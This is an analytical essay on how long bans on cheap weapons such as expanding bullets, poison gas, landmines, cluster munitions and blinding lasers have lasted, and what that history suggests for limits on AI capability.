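# How long weapons bans lasted once the weapons were cheap, and what that implies for limits on AI capability

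## The five bans and how to judge whether they lasted

Since 1899 states have agreed to outlaw several kinds of weapon that an ordinary army can afford, among them expanding bullets, poison gas and landmines. Some of these bans still restrain almost every government, while others have lost members or force. This history matters for artificial intelligence because governments are discussing limits on the most capable AI models, and any given level of capability costs less to reach each year. Finland joined the ban on anti-personnel mines in 2012 and destroyed more than a million of them, but in October 2026 its army disclosed that it was looking for suppliers of a million new ones. Nine days later President Alexander Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister convened leaders from 29 countries to discuss how to keep the most advanced AI models under human control. Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland’s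 Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, argues that the same security argument lies behind both decisions. Stubb justified leaving the mine ban by pointing to Russia, which never joined it, and a limit on AI would face the same problem with any capable state that stayed outside.

### The instruments

The five bans rest on six treaties. The oldest is a declaration from the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, in which states agreed not to use bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body, such as those with a hard jacket that leaves part of the core bare. It forbids only their use, so a party may still make, own and sell them. It binds the parties only in wars with one another, and it stops applying if a state outside the declaration joins the war.

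The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbids the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war but does not ban possessing them. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if another nation broke it, as Scharre and Lamberth recount in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study of past weapons limits and their lessons for military AI. For these powers the protocol was in practice a promise not to use gas first. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997, bans developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring chemical weapons as well as using them. It also obliges its members to destroy the weapons they hold and lets an international organisation in The Hague inspect them.

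Protocol IV of 1995 belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty to which states attach separate rules for particular weapons. The protocol forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Lasers that temporarily dazzle soldiers remain lawful.

Anti-personnel mines explode when a person steps on or touches them. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, outlaws their use, stockpiling, production and transfer. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 does the same for bombs, shells and rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, many of which fail to go off and lie in the ground like mines. A core group of governments and campaigners negotiated each treaty outside the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for such talks, and went ahead without several of the largest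 owners of the weapons.

The table counts states parties, meaning states that a treaty binds because they have ratified or acceded to it.

| Treaty | What it forbids | States parties | Military powers outside | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration on expanding bullets, 1899 | Use, in wars between parties | 35 | United States | No |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Use in war | About 145 | None of the major powers | No |
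| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Use, possession, production, transfer | 193 | Egypt, Israel (signed only), North Korea | Yes |
| Protocol IV on blinding lasers, 1995 | Use, transfer | About 110 | Iran, North Korea | No |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Use, possession, production, transfer | 162 (June 2026) | China, India, Russia, South Korea, United States | No; parties report on their stocks |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Use, possession, production, transfer | 112 (September 2026) | China, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, United States | No; parties report on their stocks |

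The figure of 35 for bullets leaves out three of the 38 entries in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of bullets*, because Austria-Hungary, the union of Sweden and Norway, and Yugoslavia no longer exist. Russia, China, India and the United Kingdom are all on the list.

Three of the treaties forbid everything from production to use. Two of these are the treaties that the largest number of major military powers have not joined. But nearly every state belongs to the third, the Chemical Weapons Convention, so a broad ban doesn't necessarily keep those powers away.

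### Joining, leaving and customary law

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. Its government first signs, which signals support and carries a general duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It later ratifies, after whatever approval its own law requires, and only then does the state become a party. A state that did not sign in time can accede, which has the same effect as signing and ratifying together. Years can pass between the two steps. Ukraine signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1999 and ratified it in 2005, according to *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026). The treaty's duties often begin later still. Lebanon deposited its accession to the Mine Ban Treaty on 1 May 2026, but the treaty enters into force for Lebanon on 1 November, according to *Lebanon* (2026), the notice sent out by the United Nations as the treaty's depositary.

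Published counts sometimes combine signatories with states parties. Human Rights Watch (2026) refers to 124 member countries of the cluster munitions convention, which includes 12 signatories as well as the 112 states parties. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *CCM Political Declaration, at the occasion of the Third Review Conference* (2026), a draft for the treaty's September meeting, gives 112, which is the number of states the full ban binds.

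Most of these agreements also set a notice period for withdrawal. The bullets declaration requires a year's notice, and a withdrawal affects only the state that gives it, according to the text in DIPublico's *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets*. The framework treaty behind the laser protocol also requires a year. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave on 90 days' notice, but it must cite extraordinary events that have put its supreme interests at risk. The Geneva Protocol has no exit clause. The mine and cluster treaties require six months' notice, and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war.

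Five states used the mine treaty's withdrawal clause in 2025. According to MAG, a demining charity, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and the dates for Finland and Poland were 10 January and 20 February 2026. Ukraine could not leave this way because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty instead. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the other parties rejected the move at their December meeting and affirmed that the treaty does not permit suspension. Ukraine legally remains a state party. The bar on leaving during a war may give a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, before it knows whether it will need the weapon.

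States are also bound by customary law, which consists of rules that states consistently follow in the belief that the law requires it. These rules bind governments that never joined a treaty and those that have left one, so the bullets declaration's 35 parties are a poor guide to how many states face a legal prohibition. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the laws of war, regards the bans on expanding bullets, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as customary, though the United States contests the rule on bullets. The Committee has not made the same claim for a total ban on anti-personnel mines or cluster munitions. If the Committee is right, Finland's withdrawal freed it to buy mines, but a state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention would still have no right to use gas.

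### Four measures of durability

Scharre and Lamberth call arms control successful when it restrains how states develop, produce, deploy or use a weapon. They treat success as a matter of degree and note that some agreements work only for a time. Durability here means how far a ban keeps restraining states over time. Four measures capture most of it: use, arsenals and production, membership, and scope. A loss on any of them counts as erosion, even if no state has broken the law.

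The most obvious way to judge a ban is by whether the weapon is still used. By that measure, the ban on cluster munitions has held among the treaty's members but has not ended regular use by other countries. Human Rights Watch reports no confirmed use by any state party since 2008, but it also reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine, all outside the treaty, used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

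Casualty totals are a weaker guide to whether a ban lasted. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that landmines and explosive remnants of war killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, a total of 6,270. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the highest total since 2020, and attributes this partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. But many of these weapons kill decades after they were laid, so a year's casualties reflect both past and current conduct.

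A sound measure of arsenals and production has to cover what states hold and make today. The usual evidence is the number of weapons destroyed, which can only go up. In its *Statement from the Convention President on Lebanon’s Accession to Mine Ban Convention* (2026), the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's secretariat, credits the parties with destroying over 53 million mines. That total presumably still includes Finland's million, and it would still include them if Finland bought a million replacements.

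Membership totals need the same care. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, observes that it is hard to call a ban successful if most states have ratified it but those that make or use the weapon have not. In the year to May 2026, the Mine Ban Treaty lost five members and gained three, a net loss of two. But the five that left (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) all border Russia on land, Lithuania and Poland at its Kaliningrad exclave, while the three that joined were Lebanon and two small Pacific island states, the Marshall Islands and Tonga.

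Scope is what the ban covers in practice. It shrinks when governments read the text more narrowly, or when engineers achieve the same effect by a method the text does not mention. Another of the 1899 Hague declarations banned projectiles that spread poison gas. It did not mention gas released from canisters, and Germany exploited the omission in its early gas attacks of the First World War.

The measures can give very different results for the same ban. Suppose ten states ban a shell that scatters burning dust, and each owns 1,000. Twenty years later, no one has fired any. Nine states have destroyed their stocks, and the tenth has left the treaty and built up to 5,000. Two of the nine have decided that the ban does not cover shells whose dust burns at a lower temperature, and each has bought 3,000 of those.

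No state has violated this ban by using the weapons, and nine out of ten states have remained members. The stock of shells that everyone agrees are illegal has halved, from 10,000 to 5,000. Including the cooler shells, the total is 11,000, which is more than at the start. The ban looks like a success if judged only by use, but the first war between these states could quickly change that.

### The counterfactual problem

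All four measures describe what happened under a ban. To judge how much of it happened because of the ban, one has to guess what armies would have done without it. Suppose that, with bans in place, armies use weapon A in one war out of fifty and weapon B in ten. If they would otherwise have used A in two wars and B in forty, ban A prevented one case of use and ban B prevented thirty, even though armies still used B ten times as often as A.

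A ban on a weapon that nobody wants will therefore look durable on every measure. Scharre and Lamberth acknowledge that many of the successful bans in their historical survey covered weapons that were not particularly effective. Among the five bans, the one on blinding lasers is the most open to this doubt. Scharre and Lamberth attribute its success partly to its narrowness, because an army can still use a laser to dazzle an enemy and so loses little by giving up permanent blinding.

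They do not think low military value explains everything, and they offer gas as a counterexample. Even the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks and protective suits, which slow soldiers down and spoil their aim. They argue that if usefulness alone decided the matter, far more states would use chemical weapons. This is a reasonable argument, but it leaves reciprocity as a rival explanation, with each side holding back because it expects the enemy to answer a breach in kind. By their own account, Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War but never against powers that could retaliate in kind, and Bashar al-Assad used it in Syria without fear of retribution. Where both sides hold gas, reciprocity may explain why neither uses it, and the treaty may have added little.

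Comparing members with non-members helps somewhat. No party to the cluster munitions convention is confirmed to have used the weapons, while there were five users outside it in a single year, which suggests that the ban may restrain its members. But governments that expect to need a weapon tend not to join, and Lithuania, which did join, left in March 2025. The most informative cases are the rare ones in which a state wanted the weapon, could get it and had no reason to fear retaliation, because only the ban was left to restrain it.

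### What the CSIS comparison measured

*Do weapons prohibitions work?* tries to assess directly what past bans achieved. Alicia Sanders-Zakre wrote it in February 2018 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, to forecast the effects of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. She built two "models" from earlier treaties. The first covers the Geneva Protocol and the later conventions on biological and chemical weapons, where a ban on use came decades before elimination. The second covers the Mine Ban Treaty and the Convention on Cluster Munitions. For each model, she collected figures on destruction, production and use.

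| Weapon | Destruction | Production | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 96% of declared stockpiles | No figure | Fewer casualties since the 1993 convention, but use in Syria |
| Anti-personnel mines | More than 53 million by parties; perhaps 50 million left outside the treaty | 41 of more than 50 producing countries have stopped | Myanmar and North Korea the only state users in the past year |
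| Cluster munitions | 97% of the parties' stockpiled munitions | 18 of 34 producing countries have stopped | Reported in Syria and Yemen in 2017 |

Sanders-Zakre concluded that the bans had strengthened norms against the weapons and led member states to destroy their arsenals. She also saw an effect on countries that had not joined, such as the United States. In 2014 the United States ruled out using landmines anywhere except the Korean peninsula, and in 2016 Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced that it would stop making them. She conceded that a link between a ban and a stronger norm is difficult to prove, and noted that the mine and cluster treaties were too recent for more than a short-term verdict.

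Her caution was warranted, because these tallies have no comparison group. The states that destroyed their mines had chosen to give them up, and the tallies don't measure how many they would have scrapped without a treaty. The denominators also make the bans look more successful. The chemical figure covers only stocks that governments declared, and the cluster figure covers only the parties, leaving out 47 states that owned cluster bombs but had not signed.

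The chemical evidence is also weaker than it looks because, of the wars Sanders-Zakre lists, only Syria's tests the Chemical Weapons Convention. The others, including the Second World War, Vietnam and the war between Iran and Iraq, came before the convention took effect. She dates its entry into force to 1993, four years too early. She also writes that no one has used biological weapons in combat since 1925, but Japanese forces spread plague in China during the Second World War. Japan had signed the Geneva Protocol by then but had not ratified it.

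Events since 2018 have most weakened the evidence about countries outside the treaty. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, breaking a 32-year moratorium on exports. Abramson reports that a December 2025 memo from the US defence secretary removed the geographic limits on American mine use. A government that limits itself without joining a treaty can drop those limits without notice or a vote. Landmine Monitor's 2025 account of users is also longer than its 2018 one, describing widespread use by Russia and Myanmar, signs of new use by Ukraine, and allegations against Cambodia. Ukraine and Cambodia are both parties to the treaty.

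Sanders-Zakre did not examine expanding bullets or blinding lasers, and she did not track membership or scope over time. With two models to compare, she also had little way to separate one cause from another. Unlike the mine and cluster treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and had the support of the weapon's major owners from the start. Either difference could explain its better membership record, as could the long stigma against poison that preceded both.

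## What it means for a weapon to be cheap

People who call a landmine cheap may mean any of four costs. The unit price is what one more mine costs a state that can already make or buy mines. The entry cost is the money, skill and equipment that a state or group needs before it has a usable capability. The cost per military effect is what an army spends to do a job, such as delaying an attack, compared with what the best lawful substitute would cost. The fourth cost falls on the people who clear the ground and treat the wounded after the army has gone.

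These costs can change separately. A falling unit price puts a weapon in more hands only if the entry cost is low or also falls, so any test of whether price predicted the erosion of bans has to specify which price it uses. The dated figures vary in quality. The conversions below use US consumer prices and are rounded.

| Item | Cost at the time | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Tear gas for Vietnam, per pound | $4 (about 1970) | $34 |
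| Anti-personnel mine | $3–30 (mid-1990s) | $7–65 |
| Removing one mine | $300–1,000 (mid-1990s) | $650–2,200 |
| Clearing one square metre of suspect land | $0.51 (2005) | $0.87 |
| CBU-87 cluster bomb, 202 bomblets | $14,000 (1990) | $36,000 |
| Handheld laser, 1 watt | $300 (2013) | $430 |
| National nerve agent programme | $1–5 billion (1969) | $9–45 billion |
| National nuclear programme | $5–10 billion (1969) | $45–90 billion |

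### Prices before and after the bans

Most of the five weapons were not expensive when states banned them, though asking how long bans last once weapons become cheap implies that they were. An expanding bullet needs the same case, powder and lead as an ordinary bullet, but its jacket leaves the tip open. By 1899 any army with a cartridge factory could make one for about the price of the bullets it already used. No reliable price series exists for the two kinds of bullet, but the difference has always been small.

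Simple irritants were cheap too. The United States used some 15 million pounds of tear gas in Vietnam over a few years, at about $4 a pound, or around $60 million in total. Two decades later, the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly banned riot control agents, the irritants that police use, as a method of warfare.

Rethinking Schools' *Landmine Facts*, a fact sheet for teachers, gives the usual figure for the cost of making a mine, $3 to $30. Campaigners repeated that range through the 1990s, usually without a date or a method, so it indicates only the order of magnitude. Recent purchases have not yet produced a better figure. LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025) quotes the country's deputy defence minister, who promised hundreds of millions of euros for anti-tank and anti-personnel mines together and an order for tens of thousands of anti-personnel mines, which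 is not enough to work out a unit price. At the old prices, the million mines that Finland wants would cost between $7 million and $65 million, less than one new fighter jet, though modern mines may well cost more.

Cluster munitions are harder to price because the term covers everything from artillery shells to large aircraft bombs. The US Air Force listed its CBU-87 bomb at about $14,000 in 1990, which comes to about $180 per bomblet in today's money. That is cheap for a state that already has the aircraft. By 2008, when states adopted the ban, many armies also held large stocks they had paid for decades earlier.

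Lasers are the clearest case of a price that fell after the ban. In October 1995, when states adopted the laser protocol, a watt of visible laser light came mainly from laboratory machines. That winter, the Japanese engineer Shuji Nakamura and colleagues announced the first blue-violet laser diode, the kind of component that later made powerful blue handheld lasers possible. By March 2013, a 1-watt blue or green handheld laser sold for as little as $300. That price comes from a talk by Massimo Annati, a retired rear admiral who directed the European Working Group on Non-Lethal Weapons, as reported in *'Non-lethal' lasers not always as specified* (Peach, 2013). Annati said such a laser was 200 times as powerful as an office pointer and much more powerful than the dazzlers that armies used.

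Laser prices have therefore certainly fallen, but it is unclear how fast. Diode prices vary too much with colour, power and order size to give a single trend, and no equivalent handheld product existed in 1995 for comparison. The $300 figure is also not the price of a working blinding weapon. Annati counted 3,482 incidents in 2012 in which someone in the United States pointed a laser at an aircraft, and fewer than 1% caused serious injury or permanent damage. Even so, lasers are the only one of the five weapons whose price history resembles the falling cost of AI.

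### Entry cost and Aum Shinrikyo

Gas has a reputation as a weapon that anyone can afford. In 1968 the UN Secretary-General, U Thant, wrote that small laboratories and factories could make chemical and biological weapons "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly", and that almost every country might have access to them. But according to the New Zealand Press Association's *'Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind'*, a newspaper account from July 1969, a panel of 14 experts that had prepared a report at U Thant's request concluded that these weapons were not a cheap substitute for other kinds, although even a developing country could build an arsenal if it chose to.

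An estimate in the experts' report put the cost of a national programme over several years at $5–10 billion for a one-megaton nuclear weapon and $1–5 billion for 15 tons of nerve agent. The most expensive chemical programme would therefore cost as much as the cheapest nuclear one. This is a single rough estimate from an era of very large arsenals, and a state that wanted only a crude weapon could spend far less.

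Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese sect, shows what a rich private group could get for its money. Hoffman's *New and Continuing Forms of Terrorism* (2000) puts its assets at around $1 billion, or at least in the hundreds of millions. The sect recruited science and engineering graduates from leading universities and assigned up to 80 of them to chemical weapons. Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) estimates that it spent tens of millions of dollars on its weapons programme over several years.

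On 20 March 1995 members of the sect released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Japan's Ministry of Justice counts 13 people killed and more than 5,800 injured, based on the number who received compensation for injuries. The gas itself probably harmed far fewer people. Hoffman cites research which found that about 74% of those who sought treatment were suffering from shock, emotional upset or psychosomatic symptoms. The sect also tried at least nine times to spread biological agents and failed each time.

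The sect's gas killed roughly 20 people, including the victims of an earlier attack in Matsumoto. If "tens of millions" means only $20 million, the programme cost about $1 million per death, or more than $2 million in today's money. A month after the Tokyo attack, a truck bomb built by a handful of men killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. Stratfor concludes that guns and explosives remain far cheaper and more effective for causing mass casualties.

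Aum's failure is strong evidence that money and published knowledge are not enough to make an effective chemical weapon. Most of the difficulty lay in organisation and in turning a substance into a weapon, and a price per kilogram covers neither. But one group's failure doesn't settle how difficult it would be for others. Aum carried out the Tokyo attack in a hurry because it expected police raids, so the death toll may understate what its programme could have done with more time. A government also starts with advantages that the sect lacked, including a chemical industry, trained troops and no need to hide from its own police.

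### The poor man's atomic bomb

If low cost drove the spread of chemical weapons, states that wanted nuclear weapons but could not afford them should have turned to chemical ones. Michael Horowitz and Vipin Narang tested this in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?* (2014). They recorded which states pursued or possessed nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in each year from 1945 to 2000, for more than 7,000 observations of up to 187 countries. They then used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country will start a programme in a given year if it hasn't already done so.

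Horowitz and Narang's results appeared to support the popular idea. States that were pursuing nuclear weapons were about eight times as likely as others to begin pursuing chemical weapons, or about five times as likely after adjusting for wealth, alliances and other factors. Among states that already had nuclear weapons, the estimated chance of starting a chemical programme was close to zero. They inferred that states with nuclear weapons no longer want chemical ones. But states that had chemical weapons were more likely to seek nuclear ones.

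*The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) argues that the near-zero result comes from the way the data are built. Nearly all the nuclear powers acquired chemical weapons before nuclear ones. The model drops a state once it has started a chemical programme, so these countries could not count as starting one after they acquired nuclear weapons. Poor Toulabi also found that the data file behind the published results left out seven countries and gave different dates for seven others.

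Poor Toulabi then rebuilt the record of chemical and biological programmes from a wider range of sources and ran the same tests. In the new data, states were pursuing chemical weapons in 1.8% of country-years, compared with 3.4% in the data Horowitz and Narang used. Neither pursuing nor possessing nuclear weapons had a statistically significant effect on whether a state began a chemical programme. Income per person made no substantive difference in either study, which fits poorly with a theory about poor states.

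The reanalysis is the more convincing of the two, mainly because the objection about timing holds whichever dataset is used. But it rests on few cases, because only about six countries in the original data pursued nuclear and chemical weapons at the same time. A statistically insignificant result from so few countries can't rule out that a few governments chose gas because it was cheaper.

Poor Toulabi's version also suggests that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention were about a tenth as likely as non-members to start a chemical weapons programme. Horowitz and Narang had found no significant effect of membership. Part of the difference between members and non-members must come from which governments choose to join. But the pattern fits the other evidence on entry cost. Many more states could have built chemical weapons than ever tried, so something other than expense held most of them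 back.

### Cheaper than what?

An army deciding whether to break a ban compares the weapon with the legal alternative for the same job. For expanding bullets, the alternative is an ordinary bullet at almost the same price, so obeying the ban saves or costs very little. For blinding lasers, it is a dazzler. There is no reliable figure for dollars per effect in either comparison.

Poor Toulabi notes that an attacker has to deliver chemical weapons in large quantities, and that they kill fewer well-protected troops than many conventional explosives do. Against unprotected civilians, however, a chemical warhead might kill as many people as dozens of missiles carrying explosives. Chemical weapons can therefore be a poor buy for fighting an army even if they are effective for terrorising a city.

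Mines look better on this measure because they mainly substitute for soldiers. A minefield lets a smaller force hold a stretch of front, and it lets troops sleep. Mines that a soldier sets off by remote control are lawful under the Mine Ban Treaty, but someone has to stay awake to watch them. A fair cost comparison would count the wages of the sentries an anti-personnel mine replaces and the risk they would face, and no public estimate does this well. Cluster munitions are also hard to price. One shell can cover an area that would otherwise take several ordinary shells, but the saving depends on the target and on how many bomblets fail.

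Small drones have made old munitions cheaper to deliver. Before that, putting a grenade into a particular trench took a soldier at close range, a mortar crew firing many rounds, or an aircraft. Suppose an army drops $40 grenades, one per flight, from a $2,000 quadcopter that survives 20 flights. Delivery then costs $100 a grenade. If the price of quadcopters halves, delivery falls to $50, but the grenade still costs $40.

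Cheaper delivery by drone matters most for munitions that were already cheap but hard to place accurately, such as the tear gas grenades that Russian forces have dropped on Ukrainian positions. But the same drone can carry a lawful explosive grenade, so cheaper delivery doesn't by itself give the banned munition an advantage. It may even weaken the case for cluster shells, because an army that can hit soldiers one at a time has less need to scatter bomblets over a field.

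### The bill for everyone else

Mines are cheap for the army that lays them largely because somebody else pays to remove them. Rethinking Schools puts the cost of removing one mine at $300 to $1,000, and the Union of International Associations cites $1,000 to $2,000 in Afghanistan. Human Rights Watch recounts that in the mid-1990s the United Nations and the US government estimated that armies and armed groups were laying 2.5 million mines a year while deminers removed 80,000. At the prices of the time, the mines laid in one year would have cost $7.5 million to $75 million to make and $750 million to $2.5 billion to remove.

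Cost per mine is a crude measure because deminers have to search land whether or not it contains many mines. StrategyPage's *Peacekeeping* (2006) reports that in 2005 clearance teams covered 740 square kilometres for $376 million, or about 51 cents a square metre. They removed 470,000 mines and 3.75 million other explosive devices. Dividing the total cost by the number of mines gives $800 each, while dividing it by everything they removed gives $89. At the same rate per square metre, a hectare costs about $5,000 to clear, regardless of how many mines it holds.

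Very little of this money came from the armies that had laid the mines. The United States paid more than a quarter of the 2005 bill, and European countries paid most of the rest. Survivors and their families face other costs for decades. Rethinking Schools estimates that a ten-year-old who loses a limb will need 25 artificial limbs over a lifetime.

The lasting costs of the other four weapons are smaller or harder to see. Unexploded bomblets need the same slow clearance as mines, but the 2005 figures don't separate their cost from that of shells and grenades. Chemical weapons can be expensive for their owners as well as their victims. The United States spent roughly $40 billion destroying its declared stockpile, finishing in 2023. Expanding bullets and lasers leave nothing in the ground to clear, but they leave people needing surgery or living with disabilities, including permanent blindness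 from lasers. There is no reliable figure for the cost of any of these injuries.

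## Expanding bullets

A bullet wounds by transferring energy to the body it strikes. An ordinary jacketed rifle bullet that keeps its shape can pass through the body with most of its energy left. An expanding bullet has bare lead at its tip, which flattens on impact. The widened bullet slows sharply and throws the surrounding tissue outward, opening a cavity that closes within milliseconds but by then has destroyed much of the tissue around it.

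*Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* (2017), an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, gives figures for the British .303 rifle of the 1890s. Its bullet left the barrel with about 3,100 joules of energy. The fully jacketed version transferred roughly 20% of its energy to the body and the expanding version about 80%, or about 630 and 2,500 joules if the bullet struck at muzzle energy.

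In the 1880s and 1890s European armies changed to smokeless powder, which fired smaller bullets with more force than bare lead could withstand, so manufacturers enclosed the lead in a jacket. British soldiers in India complained that the new bullets passed straight through attackers without stopping them. In the mid-1890s the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a .303 bullet with an exposed lead tip, and British troops used expanding bullets in India and Sudan.

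Trobec (2026) explains in *Old Laws, New Bullets* that expanding bullets were partly a return to older practice, because the soft lead bullets of earlier decades had also deformed on impact. In 1874 Sweden proposed extending an existing ban on explosive bullets to cover soft lead ones, but the proposal failed because replacing them would have cost armies too much. The price that mattered was the cost of complying with a ban, which had fallen to almost nothing by 1899 because most armies had already paid for jacketed bullets.

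### The 1899 declaration

*Humanitarian bullets and man-killers* (Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth) attributes the ban largely to a media spectacle about the wounds that British bullets caused in colonial wars. Newspapers printed graphic pictures of the wounds, and the British government responded with a publicity campaign, according to *Bullets That Do Not Kill* (Abbenhuis, 2026). Expanding bullets were not on the original agenda of the Hague conference. The Swiss delegation raised the issue, with Dutch support.

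Supporters of a ban relied on poor evidence. The Small Arms Defense Journal, a trade magazine, points out that they used a German surgeon's experiments, which were done with a civilian rifle and hunting ammunition instead of the British bullet. Sir John Ardagh, the British delegate, argued that colonial troops needed a bullet that would stop a charging man. William Crozier, an American officer, objected to defining the weapon by its construction, since someone might invent a bullet that expanded evenly and caused no needless cruelty. He wanted a general rule against excessive injury, but other delegations thought a vague rule would be easier to evade. The conference adopted the declaration by 22 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining.

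Under its participation clause, the declaration applies only among its parties, so Britain could have joined and kept using dum-dums against its colonial opponents. It voted against the ban anyway, which suggests that it also wanted the option of using expanding bullets in Europe. Factories in Britain were making them too. Yet the *Small Arms Defense Journal* reports that British forces did not use their expanding round in the South African war of 1899–1902, although no treaty prohibited it. Britain joined the declaration in 1907.

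The same clause made the ban fragile in a large war. The United States never joined, so the declaration stopped binding the belligerents of the First World War no later than April 1917, when the United States entered. There is no good evidence that any army made expanding rifle bullets general issue after that, which suggests that the declaration was not the only thing restraining them.

### Custom and criminal law

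A customary rule has no participation clause. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross listed the ban as a customary rule, Rule 77, in much the same words as the declaration. The Committee applies it to civil wars as well as wars between states, so in its view the rule also protects rebels.

Boothby, an air commodore in the Royal Air Force, accepts in *Differences in the Law of Weaponry When Applied to Non-International Armed Conflicts* that some rule against expanding bullets exists, but doubts the wording. "Bullets which expand" could mean bullets designed to expand, bullets that normally do, or any bullet that might. Boothby would tie the rule to the purpose of the bullet's design and to the general ban on unnecessary suffering. The United States contests the rule altogether, and its military manual treats expanding bullets as unlawful only if they are designed to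 cause superfluous injury.

The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, made it a war crime to use expanding bullets in wars between states. In 2010 a review conference in Kampala, Uganda, agreed by consensus to add the same crime for civil wars, which the 1899 text had never covered. But the Kampala resolution records an understanding that a person commits the crime only by using the bullets to aggravate suffering uselessly. For both kinds of war, the court's elements of the crime require that the person knew the bullets would have this effect.

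Boothby infers that a soldier who fires an expanding bullet at a suicide bomber, to stop the bomber instantly and protect civilians, would not be guilty, because the extra injury serves a purpose. The declaration has no such exception, so if Boothby is right, a soldier could breach it without committing the crime. However, the judges must take the elements into account but are not bound by them, so they could read the offence more strictly.

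### The record of use

Accusations of using expanding bullets have been far more common than proof. 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015) reports that German newspapers accused the French of firing dum-dums soon after the First World War began. Germany then complained officially about an unjacketed, flat-nosed British revolver bullet. Britain hastily withdrew it from the front, though similar revolver rounds stayed in service. Several armies short of modern rifles issued old ones with plain lead bullets, which expanded but which governments accepted as lawful. Individual soldiers also filed down bullet tips, which made the bullets inaccurate and could damage the gun.

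Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, knew of no proven violation and concluded that in this respect the treaty could count as effective. The *Small Arms Defense Journal* cites one wartime exception, the German High Command's decision in the Second World War to let snipers on the Eastern Front fire aerial spotting rounds at soldiers. But those rounds carried an explosive charge, so they fall more naturally under the older ban on explosive bullets. The United States acknowledges using expanding bullets in counter-terrorism and hostage rescue operations, some of them during armed conflicts. It never joined the declaration, so this broke no treaty, but it does conflict with Rule 77 as the Red Cross words it.

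The lack of a proven violation is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because violations are hard to prove. Lawful bullets can cause wounds as severe as those from expanding bullets, so a surgeon's report is rarely enough. Investigators need the bullet or unfired cartridges. To hold a government responsible, they also need evidence that commanders issued the ammunition, since a soldier can alter a bullet or buy hunting rounds. Any accusation from the war in Ukraine needs the same evidence.

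### Police bullets and military pistols

The ban had no effect on the spread of expanding bullets outside war. Hunters and police forces adopted them after 1899, and most pistols came to fire them (Abbenhuis 2026, *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*). "Dum-dum" survived as a term of abuse for whoever was firing. Police in New York, France and Switzerland use expanding bullets because they are more likely to stop a gunman before he can shoot back and less likely to pass through him and hit a bystander.

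This arrangement resembles the one for tear gas, and critics object to it for opposite reasons. Some campaigners ask why police may shoot citizens with a bullet that soldiers may not use against an enemy. The American manual cites wide police use as evidence that states don't consider the bullets inherently inhumane.

The usual reply is that police pistol bullets transfer less energy than rifle bullets. A 9 mm police pistol bullet leaves the barrel with about 490 joules. Even if it expands and transfers all of that to the body, this is less than the roughly 630 joules from a jacketed .303 rifle bullet that passed through cleanly. Coupland and Loye put the death rate from a 500-joule abdominal wound at about 12% where surgery is available. For a 3,000-joule wound, it is above 50% and perhaps near 90%. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* concludes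 that police pistol rounds break the letter of the declaration but respect its spirit.

This is a good answer to the claim that police are firing the dum-dums of 1899. It is less useful to an army choosing pistol ammunition, which has to compare an expanding pistol bullet with a jacketed one of the same energy. It also fails when police use rifles, as in March 2000, when a Swiss police sniper killed a barricaded gunman with an expanding bullet from a military rifle. To justify such cases, the 2017 article relies on the rules for using force. Police may shoot to kill only when that is strictly unavoidable to protect life, whereas a soldier may generally attack an enemy combatant who threatens nobody at that moment.

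By the same reasoning, the article would allow expanding bullets in planned military operations to free hostages, even when the hostage-takers belong to an enemy force, provided that the troops follow police rules on lethal force. It would not let ordinary soldiers carry them, because an occupying soldier might have to fire one kind of bullet to protect civilians and another to defend himself. The article argues that this would be too complicated to work.

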